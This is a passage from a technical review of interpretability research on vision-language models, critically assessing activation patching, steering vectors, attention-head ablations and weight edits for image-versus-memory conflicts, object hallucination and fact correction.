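Li and colleagues have more direct evidence, though for a different attribute. Using only ordinary photographs, they trained an image generator to redraw pictures from a VLM's final-layer image tokens. They then gave it the tokens from pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. The three VLMs they used answered almost none of the questions about these animals correctly, yet human judges found the altered number of legs in 93 to 98% of the redrawn pictures. A generator trained only on ordinary animals would be unlikely to draw a fifth leg unless the tokens encoded it.

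But a model's image tokens can encode five legs without the model having counted them. The final-layer image tokens also don't feed into any later layer, so the information in them may never have reached the position where the model produces its answer.

### Replacing the blue banana's states with a yellow one's

To choose where to patch, *Arbitration Failure* applies the logit lens at every layer and compares the scores of the image answer and the memory answer, allowing for six ways of writing each colour. It looks for the crossover, the layer where the image answer overtakes the memory answer, which is layer 26 in InternVL2-8B. In its worked examples, the patches are at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 18 in Qwen2-VL-7B and layer 19 in InternVL2-8B, seven layers before InternVL2's crossover.

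The recipient was a run on a recoloured image, such as a blue banana, and the donor was a run on the ordinary yellow one. In nine models, each tested on 100 images, replacing the states at every position changed 60 to 84% of answers from the image answer to the memory answer. Among images where the model had originally given the image answer, it changed 79 to 94%.

This is the reverse of a repair, because it turns a correct "blue" into an incorrect "yellow". It shows that the patched states influence the answer, but a full-sequence patch is bound to carry over the first word of the donor's output. This also casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that some patches failed because other layers compensated. More likely, the donor's output in those cases did not begin with the expected colour word either.

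None of the 900 patches changed a memory answer into an image answer, but no donor contained any blue, so the patches could not have produced the answer "blue". Every donor was an ordinary image, for which "yellow" is both the image answer and the memory answer. The result is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that the influence runs in only one direction. A test of repair would start with a run in which the model wrongly called the blue banana yellow, and use a donor image that the model had described correctly, such as one of a blue cup.

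Patching only some of the positions is more informative:

| States replaced at the chosen layer | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| All positions | 60–84% change to the memory answer |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% change |
| Last token only | 0–1% change |
| Image tokens only, LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus | 97–101% of the all-position effect |
| Image tokens only, Qwen2-VL-7B | 70% of the all-position effect |
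| Image tokens only, three largest models | 100% of the all-position effect |

At these layers, the colour is evidently still in the image tokens. Qwen2-VL-7B is a partial exception. Replacing its text tokens alone did almost nothing, but replacing them along with the image tokens had a larger effect than replacing the image tokens alone. Some of the colour information had probably already been copied to the text positions, so that either copy was sometimes enough to preserve the answer.

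### Steering towards the image answer

The researchers then tried a fixed edit. They averaged a layer's states over all token positions, first for recoloured images and then for ordinary ones, and took the difference as a steering vector:

d = mean h(recoloured images) − mean h(ordinary images)

h′(t) = h(t) + α × d, at every position t

They kept adding this vector while the model generated its answer, and tried seven strengths α from 0 to 3 at five layers in each model. Adding it only at the last token had no effect. The vector averages over many different colour changes, so it can't simply represent "blue". If it helps, it presumably strengthens something that recoloured images have in common, or makes the model rely less on memory.

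They also tested a version that used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents a state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. This version strengthened the 50 features most associated with recoloured images, weakened the 50 most associated with ordinary ones, and added the resulting change to every position.

Both methods used 200 images for fitting and 293 for testing. The table gives the results at each method's best layer, with the error counts worked out from the reported accuracies.

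| Model | Errors before | Steering vector: corrected / broken | SAE: corrected / broken | Accuracy before | Best accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41 | 6 / 2 | 6 / 0 | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| InternVL2-8B | 48 | 16 / 6 | 14 / 3 | 83.6% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34 | 11 / 1 | 8 / 2 | 88.4% | 91.8% |

These edits correct natural errors without a donor, which was not tried with the patches. But neither method corrected more than a third of any model's errors.

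The gains are probably somewhat inflated as well. All 493 images were used for either fitting or testing, which left none for choosing the layer and strength separately, and the table gives the results for the layer that did best on the test images. The strengths tried included 0, so the best setting could not score below the unedited model. The paper reports that some settings lowered performance, but its table covers only the best ones and doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost at high strengths.

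With so few changed answers, the net gain could also be due to chance. If the steering vector were as likely to break an answer as to correct one, a split at least as uneven as InternVL2's 16 to 6 would occur about 5% of the time. This figure does not account for the testing of 30 combinations of layer and non-zero strength. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would help, because in other experiments random changes produced a good share of the apparent corrections.

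Steering mostly worked best at layers other than those used for patching. In InternVL2, the vector raised accuracy by 3.4 points at layer 3 and by 2.4 at layers 6 and 13. The vector added only 0.3 points at the crossover and nothing at layer 19, where the full-sequence patch had worked so well. The researchers conclude that the model's choice becomes visible at the crossover but should be changed elsewhere.

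*Bigger Is Not Better* argues for intervening early because models commit to the answer from memory in the first layers, before visual information enters the computation in the middle layers. It proposes placing an SAE even earlier, between the vision encoder and the connector. It also reports that in six model families, larger models rely more on memory. Larger models therefore won't necessarily make fewer of these errors, although the largest model in *Arbitration Failure*, Qwen2-VL-72B, gave the wrong answer for only 4% of images.

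### Changing the question instead of the image

Lietzow and colleagues kept the recoloured picture fixed and changed the question from "What color is this strawberry here?" to "What color is a strawberry usually?" They used only pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly, and copied states at the last token from each run into the other.

Their flip rate for patching is the share of examples in which the patch changes the model's top-ranked word:

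F = examples whose top word changes / all examples patched

This measure counts a change to any other word as a flip, so a patch that damages the answer can count even if it doesn't produce the other run's colour. They also report a recovery rate, based on the logit difference between the two colours.

When they patched the whole last-token state, a state from the "here" run changed half of the "usually" answers several layers earlier than a state from the "usually" run changed half of the "here" answers. They then patched individual attention heads and found between 8 and 24 in each model that moved the answer towards the donor's in both directions. They call these promoting heads. To test whether the models needed them, they set the heads' outputs at the last token to zero and counted how often the answer changed to the competing colour.

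| Model | Pictures used | First layer with 50% flips, "here" into "usually" | First layer with 50% flips, "usually" into "here" | Promoting heads | "Usually" answers flipped by removing heads | "Here" answers flipped by removing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73 | 24 | 28 | 9 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 212 | 18 | 21 | 21 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 80 | 12 | 31 | 24 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
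| PaliGemma 2 3B | 121 | 13 | 25 | 8 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 177 | 31 | 40 | 12 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that a model reports what the image shows by default and needs a small set of heads to override it with memory. In PaliGemma 2 3B, much of this override depends on head 7 in layer 15, and removing that head alone flipped 58.7% of "usually" answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the override is spread across several heads, and removing any one of the heads they list flipped no more than 9.4%.

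The promoting heads also seem to have different functions. A few in the late layers write the colour word into the residual stream. Most of the others have no such direct effect, and in the Qwen and LLaVA models they shift attention between the image and the text depending on the question. MLPs mattered less than heads in all five models, although removing the promoting MLPs in Qwen2.5-VL-3B still flipped 74.0% of "usually" answers.

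Part of the asymmetry may come from differences in the answers' margins before the intervention. The models often failed the "usually" question on recoloured pictures, so even their correct answers may have had small margins that many disturbances could overturn. Lietzow and colleagues also removed a second group of heads, which had opposed the donor's answer during patching, and this flipped only 0.5 to 19.2% of "usually" answers. That makes general damage a less likely explanation, but this group was smaller than the group of promoting heads in every model. Removing random groups of the same size as the promoting heads would be a better test.

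The choice of contrast also matters. When Lietzow and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed the image instead, they found a different but overlapping set of heads. Removing that set flipped up to 40.6% of "here" answers. In three of the five models, it affected "here" answers more than "usually" answers, the reverse of the main result. They note that 40.6% is still far below the 68 to 96% in the main experiment, so "here" answers still look harder to disrupt, though they depend on particular heads in at least some models.

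As in *Arbitration Failure*, none of these patches corrected an error. Both runs started with correct answers, and "blue" is wrong when the question is about the usual colour of strawberries. The experiments suggest that strengthening the promoting heads might help models that wrongly answer "blue" to that question, but Lietzow and colleagues only removed those heads.

### Why the two studies found different locations

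*Arbitration Failure* concludes that last-token patching, which is standard in text-only models, does not work in VLMs, but Lietzow and colleagues obtained large effects with it. The two studies' different contrasts don't fully explain the disagreement, because last-token patches in the second half of the network also worked when Lietzow and colleagues kept the question fixed and swapped a recoloured image for an ordinary one.

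The depth of the patch probably explains most of the disagreement. *Arbitration Failure* patched each model at a single layer, such as layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the left-right experiments, position information was in the image tokens in early layers and reached the last token only in late layers. If colour takes a similar route, patching the last token at layer 12 is too early, because later layers can still read blue from the recipient's image tokens, leaving the patch with no effect.

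The two contrasts also transfer different information. Swapping a yellow banana for a blue one changes the colour that the states contain, while swapping "here" for "usually" changes only which of two available answers the model should give. This may explain why a last-token patch could already flip answers at layer 12 in LLaVA-NeXT when only the question differed. The pasted state may have contained an instruction to report the picture, and later heads could then have retrieved the colour. If so, early flips don't show that the colour had reached the last token by that layer, which weakens Lietzow and colleagues' reading that visual information appears first at the last token.

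So the image tokens in *Arbitration Failure* could matter because they supply the colour, and the late heads in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* could matter because they select between that colour and the remembered one. Lietzow and colleagues limit their claims to this late stage and suggest pairing each image with each question to isolate the selection more cleanly.

### Edits that can favour either source

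Two other groups developed edits that can push a model towards the image or towards memory. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) paired pictures of absurd scenes with sentences to complete, such as a wolf howling at the sun with "The wolf is howling at the". They used the logit lens to select 20 attention heads that favoured the image answer and 20 that favoured the memory answer, mostly in late layers. At the last token, they then changed how strongly the image-favouring heads attended to the image and the memory-favouring heads attended to the text.

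LLaVA-NeXT-7B originally ranked the memory answer above the image answer in 27% of cases. Reweighting the heads towards memory raised this to 74%, and reweighting them towards the image lowered it to 16%. The same change to 100 random heads had little effect. Reweighting towards the image is the change that would stop a model from completing the sentence with "moon", but it removed only about 40% of the memory answers.

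Ortu and colleagues also checked for side effects on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present. Accuracy did not change when they suppressed the image heads' attention to the picture. This is reassuring about that half of the edit that favours memory, but the check doesn't cover the opposite edit, which favours the image.

Li and colleagues learned a single direction that can be set to favour either source. They first fine-tuned each model to obey the instructions "Consider only the image" and "Ignore the image", because the original models rarely managed both on the same example. Patching attention outputs at the last token of the fine-tuned models showed which layers mattered, such as layers 13 to 21 in Qwen3.5-9B. In the last of these layers, they trained a unit vector u so that replacing a state's component along u would change the answer to the donor's. They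 then set that component to a constant in the original model, without any instruction in the prompt:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c × u

The edit changes only the component of the state along u, with one value of c favouring the image and another favouring memory. Li and colleagues counted an example as correct only if the right answer outranked the other under both settings. Choosing at random would give 25%. The original models, with written instructions, averaged 14.7%, because they tended to favour the same answer whichever instruction they received. The edit raised this to 37.7%, while editing along a random direction in the same layers gave 5.9%. Fine-tuning reached 52.7%.

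They fitted and tuned the direction only on conflicts about a scene's setting, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert, but also tested it on conflicts about colour, size, count and weight. This is a much harder test of generalization than the one in *Arbitration Failure*. The table compares the four interventions.

| Intervention | New images or objects | New attributes | New models | Questions where memory is right |
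|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arbitration Failure*, steering vector and SAE | 293 images not used for fitting | no, colour only | no, fitted separately for three | not tested |
| Ortu and colleagues, reweighted heads | a second dataset, with heads chosen again | mixed scenes, no separate test | no, heads chosen separately for two | not tested separately |
| Lietzow and colleagues, removed heads | 17 to 33 absurd scenes per model, with heads chosen again | yes, with heads chosen again | no, heads chosen separately for five | 68–96% of correct colour answers lost |
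| Li and colleagues, learned direction | yes | yes, four kinds of conflict | no, fitted separately for six | accuracy rose from 68.9% to 77.6% with the edit set to memory |

Reselecting the heads on a second dataset shows that a similar mechanism operates there, but this is weaker evidence for a repair than applying the original edit unchanged. Lietzow and colleagues recovered most of the same heads on the absurd scenes, including all 12 in PaliGemma 2 10B, so the original sets of heads might well have transferred.

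The improvement on memory questions in Li and colleagues' test depends on selecting the memory setting for those questions. The edit doesn't select the setting itself, so the user would have to decide for each question whether the answer should come from the picture or from memory. Unlike an oracle patch, this doesn't require knowing the answer, and the question's wording often makes the choice obvious. But using a single setting for every question would favour one source even where the other was right.

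## Reports of objects that are not in the image

A vision-language model may report objects that are not in the image, an error researchers call object hallucination. For example, it may describe a chair beside a dining table that has none, or answer "yes" when asked whether a street with no bus contains one. The error resembles a conflict between image and memory, but it can occur even when nothing in the picture is unusual. The model often adds an object that is common in that kind of scene.

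Two groups have used patching to look for the source of the error, and each then built an edit that needs no donor. In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) added a model's own middle-layer outputs to its later layers. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination*, Liu and colleagues weakened selected components in five models. Both edits made models invent fewer objects. But much of the first edit's gain on yes/no questions disappears when it is compared with stronger baselines, and the second edit made models miss real objects about as often as it stopped them from inventing others.

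### Counting invented objects

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The most common version uses 500 photographs from COCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. Each photograph comes with three questions about objects present in it and three about absent objects.

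POPE has three splits, which differ only in how the absent objects are chosen. The random split picks them at random, the popular split uses the most frequent objects in the collection, and the adversarial split uses those that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph. Each split has 3,000 questions, and the 1,500 with the answer "yes" are the same in all three. Researchers report accuracy and the F1 score, which ignores correct "no" answers:

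F1 = 2 × correct "yes" / (2 × correct "yes" + false "yes" + missed objects)

The labels contain errors. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the photographs and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, while only 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong. In one case, COCO's annotators had labelled a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. A model that made no mistakes would still lose about 6 points of accuracy on the adversarial split, and pushing a model towards "yes" can raise its score by making it confirm objects that aren't there.

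CHAIR, the other common measure, checks the objects mentioned in a caption against the labels for the photograph. It has a sentence-level and an instance-level rate:

sentence rate = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

instance rate = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

Li and colleagues print these two formulas with their labels swapped. *IRIS* (2026) labels the rates as sentence-level and instance-level in the usual way, and only that order is plausible for their results. A model can lower both rates by mentioning only the most obvious objects, so captions should also be scored on recall, the share of objects in the picture that they mention.

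### Tracing how a correct "yes" forms

Li and colleagues traced object recognition in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat with 500 COCO photographs. They asked each model whether a photograph contained a particular object, which it always did, and recorded the probability of "yes". They then added Gaussian noise to the whole image and restored the hidden states from the clean run one location at a time. The recovery rate is the share of the lost probability that each restoration recovered.

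The input tokens were divided into seven groups. Three contained the image tokens before, on and after the object. The other four contained the first part of the text, the object's name, the later text, and the last token. Each patched run restored the attention output, the MLP output or the whole residual-stream state for one group at one layer. With 32 layers, this makes 3 × 32 × 7 = 672 runs for each photograph.

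The results match the route that position information takes in left-right questions. Restoring MLP outputs had the strongest effect at the object's image tokens in early layers, at its name in middle layers, and then at the last token. Restoring the last token's attention output had a strong effect in the middle layers. Across 3,000 questions, the last token's attention to the object's image tokens and name rose sharply around layer 15. Li and colleagues conclude that the last token gathers information about the object around that layer.

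This map shows how the models confirm objects that are present. It includes no runs in which a model reported an absent object, so it can't show where that error begins. It also can't distinguish a component that carries evidence of a chair from one that raises the score of "yes" whenever the image is clear. Li and colleagues justify their repair with earlier research suggesting that fine details encoded in the early layers gradually degrade in later ones, and that this may cause object hallucination, but their tracing doesn't test this.

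### Repeating the middle layers' output

Their edit, Intermediate Representation Injection (IRI), strengthens the last token's middle-layer outputs by adding them again in later layers. It ranks the layers by the recovery rate of their attention outputs, takes the top three as sources and the top ten as targets, and adds each source's output to every target that comes after it. With a(l) as the attention output at layer l and RR(k) as the recovery rate of source layer k, the edit is:

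b(l) = a(l) + λ × sum of [RR(k) × a(k)] over source layers k before l

a′(l) = b(l) × length of a(l) / length of b(l)

The second line restores the output's original length, so the edit changes only its direction. IRI does the same for MLP outputs, with a separate ranking and strength.

For example, suppose the target layer's output is (3, 4), which has length 5. A single source layer has the output (10, 0) and a recovery rate of 0.5, and λ is 0.26, the value used for attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The edit adds 0.26 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.3 to the first number, which gives (4.3, 4) with length 5.87. Shrinking this to length 5 gives (3.66, 3.41), which points more towards the source's output than (3, 4) did.

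The vector IRI adds changes with the picture, but IRI still counts as a fixed edit because the vector comes from the run being edited and the layers and strengths stay the same for every input. IRI raises LLaVA-1.5's time per generated token only slightly, from 36.0 to 36.5 milliseconds.

The edit repeats middle-layer outputs, so it can only amplify what those layers have already computed and would not recover detail that the encoder never captured. When Liu and colleagues introduced LLaVA-1.5, they observed that the model invented details much less often in its descriptions when it received images at a higher resolution. They suggested that a model learns to invent details when its training descriptions contain more detail than it can make out.

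### How much IRI improves the answers

On adversarial POPE, IRI raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 78.96% to 85.17%, while four other methods that need no training scored between 80.88% and 83.17%. Newer models gained much less, with Qwen2-VL-7B rising from 88.49% to 89.04% and InternVL2-8B from 86.67% to 87.69%, though Li and colleagues do not say which split these two results come from.

The low starting point probably explains much of LLaVA-1.5's gain. The starting accuracy and F1 are identical to those that *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) reports for direct sampling, in which the model draws each word at random according to its probability. A model that assigns "no" a 70% probability will still answer "yes" 30% of the time. Greedy decoding avoids these errors by always taking the most likely word. The table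 compares IRI with scores that other researchers measured for the unmodified models. The range for LLaVA-NeXT covers versions with three language backbones.

| Model and POPE split | F1, Li and colleagues' baseline | F1 with IRI | F1, unmodified model in other evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, random | 81.3 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, popular | 80.1 | 87.1 | 86.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial | 77.6 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
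| LLaVA-NeXT, random | 86.4 | 90.2 | 91.6–92.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, popular | 84.8 | 88.0 | 89.0–89.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, adversarial | 82.5 | 86.3 | 85.6–86.3 |

The figures in the last column come from Liu and colleagues for LLaVA-1.5 and from Neuhaus and Hein for LLaVA-NeXT. The comparison is rough because prompts and software differ. Still, against these figures, IRI's advantage for LLaVA-1.5 shrinks from about 7 or 8 points to between 0 and 2, and unmodified LLaVA-NeXT does better than the edited version on two of the three splits.

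IRI may have been tested with greedy decoding against a sampled baseline. An ablation is evidence against this, because an edit confined to the first ten layers scored 78.46%, close to the baseline. With greedy decoding, even an edit that had no effect should have scored several points higher. Alternatively, all the runs may have used sampling, and IRI may have raised the probability of answers that LLaVA already rated most likely. Sampling would then produce fewer accidental errors, but a user who decodes greedily would see little improvement.

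All three splits use the same questions about objects that are present, so a model with a fixed edit should answer about the same share of them correctly on each split. But the accuracy and F1 scores imply that LLaVA-1.5 with IRI answered about 86% correctly on the random split, 83% on the popular split and 79% on the adversarial split. In the sampled baseline, the three shares were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. Perhaps the settings differed between splits.

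The caption results are more convincing. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR sentence rate fell from 52.8% to 34.6% and its instance rate from 15.9% to 11.5%. Recall rose from 77.3% to 78.2% and the captions did not get shorter, so the model did not improve by describing less of the image. The baseline was not unusually weak, since *V-ITI* (2025) reports rates of 50.0% and 15.4% for the unmodified model.

Qwen2-VL-7B's sentence rate fell 43%, from 24.8% to 14.2%, but its instance rate fell only 10%, from 7.2% to 6.5%. Captions that mention fewer objects would produce this pattern, because each caption has fewer chances to include an invented object. Li and colleagues do not report recall or caption length for this model, so the improvement could partly reflect shorter captions.

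### Results further from the tracing data

The tracing and POPE both use COCO photographs and ask nearly the same question. A good score on POPE is therefore weak evidence that the edit generalizes, even if the two share no photographs. CHAIR uses a different task but still relies on COCO's object labels.

MMHal-Bench is a less similar test, with 96 images and questions in 12 categories. GPT-4 judges the answers, and by its judgments IRI lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 63.5% to 50.2%. Human annotators marked 146 responses from a mixture of benchmarks and found a smaller drop, from 67.1% to 62.0%, or about seven responses.

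IRI also raised LLaVA-1.5's total score on the existence, count, position and colour parts of MME from 565.4 to 648.3. The 565.4 baseline again matches the one for direct sampling, whose total had a standard deviation of 33 points over five runs. On MME's cognitive tasks, Qwen2-VL gained 7 points and InternVL2 3, which suggests that the edit did little harm to those abilities.

The rule is the same for every model, but its strengths vary. The attention strength λ is 0.26 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.20 for Qwen-VL-Chat and 0.15 for LLaVA-NeXT. Li and colleagues do not describe a separate set of questions for choosing these values, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. They also show tracing results for only two of the five models they edited.

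### What the map contributed

Li and colleagues tested variants of IRI on LLaVA-1.5-7B and adjusted the strengths for each one.

| Variant | Accuracy on adversarial POPE |
|---|---|
| No edit | 78.96% |
| Full IRI | 85.17% |
| MLP outputs only | 85.07% |
| Attention outputs only | 84.93% |
| Without restoring the original length | 85.07% |
| Without recovery-rate weights | 84.42% |
| One source layer instead of three | 82.92% |
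| Five target layers instead of ten | 83.32% |
| First ten layers only | 78.46% |
| Last ten layers only | 80.42% |

Removing the recovery-rate weights, which finely adjust how much each source layer contributes, lowered the score by 0.75 points, or about 22 of the 3,000 questions. The variant still used three source layers and ten target layers, apparently chosen by the same ranking, so the small drop doesn't mean that the edit works almost as well without patching.

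The choice of layers clearly matters at the extremes. Editing only the first ten layers did slightly worse than no edit, and editing only the last ten gained 1.5 points. But Li and colleagues did not test whether layers chosen at random from the middle 12 might work as well as those chosen by the ranking. Their attention measurements, which required no patching, had already pointed to layer 15.

The type of component edited hardly matters. Tracing identified the last token's attention outputs as important, but excluding them from the edit reduced the number of correct answers by only three. The evidence so far supports editing somewhere in the middle of the network, and patching is one of several ways to reach that conclusion.

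### Two groups of components

Liu and colleagues included runs in which the models invented objects. They tested five models from the Qwen, LLaVA, Llama and InternVL families on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions each. In the corrupted run, they added noise that reduced accuracy to about chance. They then restored the output of one attention or MLP block at a time and measured each block's indirect effect.

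For each component, they compared this effect between questions where the model had correctly answered "no" and questions where it had wrongly answered "yes". They expressed the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. They assigned a component to the "visual grounding pathway" if its effect was larger on correct answers (d above 0.3) and to the "hallucination pathway" if it was larger on wrong ones (d below −0.3).

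Every model had both grounding components and hallucination components. The grounding components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and the hallucination components were mostly in the early layers or at the two ends of the network. The models resemble each other only loosely, because the layer-by-layer profiles hardly matched even between the two sizes of InternVL3. The statistical test found no difference between models, but this is weak evidence of a shared pattern because each model has just 26 to 48 of these components.

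In all five models, restoring a grounding component moved the answer, on average, towards the correct one when the model had been right and away from it when the model had been wrong. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that these components have come to encode the model's expectations instead of the image. A simpler explanation is that the donor run was wrong in the second case, so restoring any component that contributed to its answer brought back the mistake.

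The patching results give less support to the name "hallucination pathway". On wrong answers, restoring those components moved the logit difference slightly towards the correct answer in four of the five models. If the components were causing the error, restoring them should have moved the difference towards the wrong answer.

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) uses a more direct criterion for cases where the text contradicts the image. It patches attention heads from a clean run into the run with the conflict and measures the change in the model's preference for the invented object over the real one. It uses this change to separate the heads that increase the error from those that reduce it.

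### Fewer false reports, more missed objects

Liu and colleagues tested the hallucination pathway by multiplying its components' outputs by 0.25 in Qwen3-VL and by 0.5 in the other models. In the table, a false "yes" is a "yes" about an object that is not in the image, and a miss is a "no" about an object that is. The miss rates are calculated from the reported accuracies and false "yes" rates, assuming equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects.

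| Model | Components suppressed | False "yes": before → after | Misses: before → after | Accuracy: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 | 8.4% → 4.0% | 15.2% → 21.6% | 88.2% → 87.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 10 of 30 | 5.0% → 3.0% | 18.0% → 20.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 20 | 18.4% → 4.4% | 12.0% → 26.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 6 | 15.6% → 5.6% | 7.6% → 21.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% |
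| InternVL3-14B | 16 | 15.5% → 9.0% | 8.5% → 15.5% | 88.0% → 87.8% |

False "yes" answers fell by 40 to 76%, and accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, but in every model misses rose by at least as much as false "yes" answers fell. Llama-3.2-Vision more than doubled its misses. Liu and colleagues describe this as a large reduction in hallucination with minimal downside, but the models mostly answered "no" more often rather than becoming better at telling whether an object was there. That may be worthwhile where inventing an object is worse than missing one, but Bendre and colleagues' constant correction suggests that shifting the answer scores could have a similar effect without patching.

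Some of these results may not be fully held out. Liu and colleagues report testing on 400 questions, but the percentages for Qwen3-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B cannot come from 400 questions. They match 500 questions exactly, so they probably include the 100 used for tuning. The tuning only chose among four scaling factors, so this is unlikely to have changed the results much.

The choice of components mattered. Scaling the same number of random components raised the false "yes" rate in all three models tested, by 0.7 to 7.2 points. In LLaVA, suppressing all 30 components lowered accuracy by 9 points, so the table shows only the ten strongest. These comparisons show that the selected components push towards "yes" more than others do, but not that the push is specific to absent objects.

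Steering vectors also reduced false "yes" answers, by an average of 4.1 points compared with 7.4 for suppression. Steering did better only on InternVL3-8B, with a reduction of 11.0 points compared with 10.0. Liu and colleagues argue that one direction can't capture the whole effect, because the leading direction accounted for only 45 to 69% of the variation they associated with hallucination. When they steered InternVL3-8B strongly the opposite way, it answered "yes" to 49 of 50 questions about objects that were present and 37 of 50 about absent ones, so at that strength the vector was mainly controlling how readily the model said "yes".

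The grounding pathway was also hard to separate from the error. Setting its components to zero reduced accuracy to about 50% in every model, which Liu and colleagues cite as evidence that the two pathways have different functions. But in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-14B, these components include the first layer's MLP, and disabling that might disrupt almost any task. Halving the grounding components in InternVL3-14B, rather than zeroing them, lowered its false "yes" rate from 20% to 8% on 100 questions and raised its accuracy from 87% to 89%. Suppressing the other pathway was supposed to produce this kind of improvement.

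Liu and colleagues then applied the same settings to AMBER, a benchmark with separate questions about the existence, attributes and relations of objects. False "yes" answers about relations fell by 36 to 47% in three models, but by only 6% in LLaVA, and they rose slightly in InternVL3-14B. On attributes, only Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B improved by more than a few percent. The correct answer to every AMBER question in this test was "no", so a general push towards "no" would also lower these rates. The uneven results suggest that the edit doesn't push all answers towards "no" equally, although an equal push could also produce them if some kinds of wrong answer are closer to the threshold than others.

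They did not test captions, general knowledge or other visual tasks, and they present suppression as a test of the mechanism, not as a method ready for use. An experimenter could check whether suppression does more than make the models cautious by subtracting a constant from the logit of "yes" until each model gave as many false "yes" answers as it did under suppression. If the constant caused as many misses as suppression did, suppressing the components would offer no advantage on these questions.

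## Correcting wrong facts by editing weights

A vision-language model can identify the building in a photograph and still name the wrong city. A steering vector is a poor remedy for a mistake about one fact because it acts on every input, so researchers have instead tried to find and rewrite the weights that hold the fact. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson et al., 2024) was an early attempt to use tracing to make a lasting correction in a VLM. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covered LLaVA-7B and a small model built on Phi-2, and researchers have since moved on to other editing methods. It is still worth following because it goes all the way from a causal map to a tested weight update.

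### Why noise on the image revealed nothing

Researchers who use noise to trace a fact in a text-only model corrupt only the tokens of its subject, such as "Space Needle", usually fewer than five. In LLaVA's case, the subject was a building shown in an image, so Basu and colleagues had to add noise to all 576 image tokens as well as to the words "this building". They then restored one position at a time, over windows of up to ten neighbouring layers, and found no location with a clear effect.

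They blame the amount of noise, because restoring one position still leaves later layers with hundreds of other corrupted tokens to read from. Noise can work on images, though. Li, Ye and colleagues later used it to trace object recognition in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but they restored whole groups of tokens at once and asked only yes/no questions.

Basu and colleagues' altered procedure keeps the image intact and changes the question:

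1. In the clean run, the model receives a photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?" The experimenter records the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the photograph is the same, but "Taj Mahal" replaces "this building". The question no longer depends on the picture, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the patched run, the experimenter copies MLP or attention outputs from the clean run into the corrupted one, at one position and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how far the probability of "Seattle" rises.

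In LLaVA, the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effect, at the last token of "this building". When Basu and colleagues gave text versions of the questions to LLaVA's language backbone alone, the effective MLPs were in layers 4 to 7, which they call middle layers although the backbone has 32. Restoring a single layer was enough in LLaVA, while the text-only model needed at least five. Basu and colleagues conclude that VLMs retrieve facts from fewer and earlier layers than text-only models do.

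The corruption may explain the difference instead. In the text-only model, the swap removes the name "Space Needle", so a successful patch has to restore the building's identity. In LLaVA, the photograph shows the Space Needle in both runs, so a patch only has to undo a change of wording. That should be easiest in early layers, just as replacing "behind" with "violin" worked in the early layers of InternVL2-1B. The map may therefore show where LLaVA detects that the question is about the picture, rather than where it stores the city. The procedure also can't reveal anything at the image tokens, because they are identical in both runs, as in the role-reversal tests.

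Other studies of VLM editing point to later layers. *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing* (2024) reports that in LLaVA-1.5, the image regions relevant to the question stand out clearly only in layers 19 to 30. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026) finds that late layers contribute most in BLIP2-OPT, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. These studies measured how much each layer contributes, not whether restoring it brings back an answer, so they don't directly contradict the early-layer result.

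### Rewriting one matrix

Basu and colleagues' editing method, MultEdit, treats one weight matrix in an MLP as a memory that turns an input vector, the key, into an output vector, the value. Suppose LLaVA answers "Chicago" to the question about the Space Needle. MultEdit first runs the model and records the key k that enters the matrix at the word "building". It then uses gradient descent to find z*, an output at that position that makes "Seattle" likely. Finally, it changes the original matrix W₀ so that k produces something close to z*:

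W* = the W that minimises ‖Wk − z*‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

The first term rewards the new answer, and the second penalises changes to the matrix. The solution has a closed form, so this last step needs no training:

W* = (λW₀ + z*kᵀ)(λI + kkᵀ)⁻¹

An equivalent form makes the effect easier to see:

W* = W₀ + (z* − W₀k)kᵀ / (λ + kᵀk)

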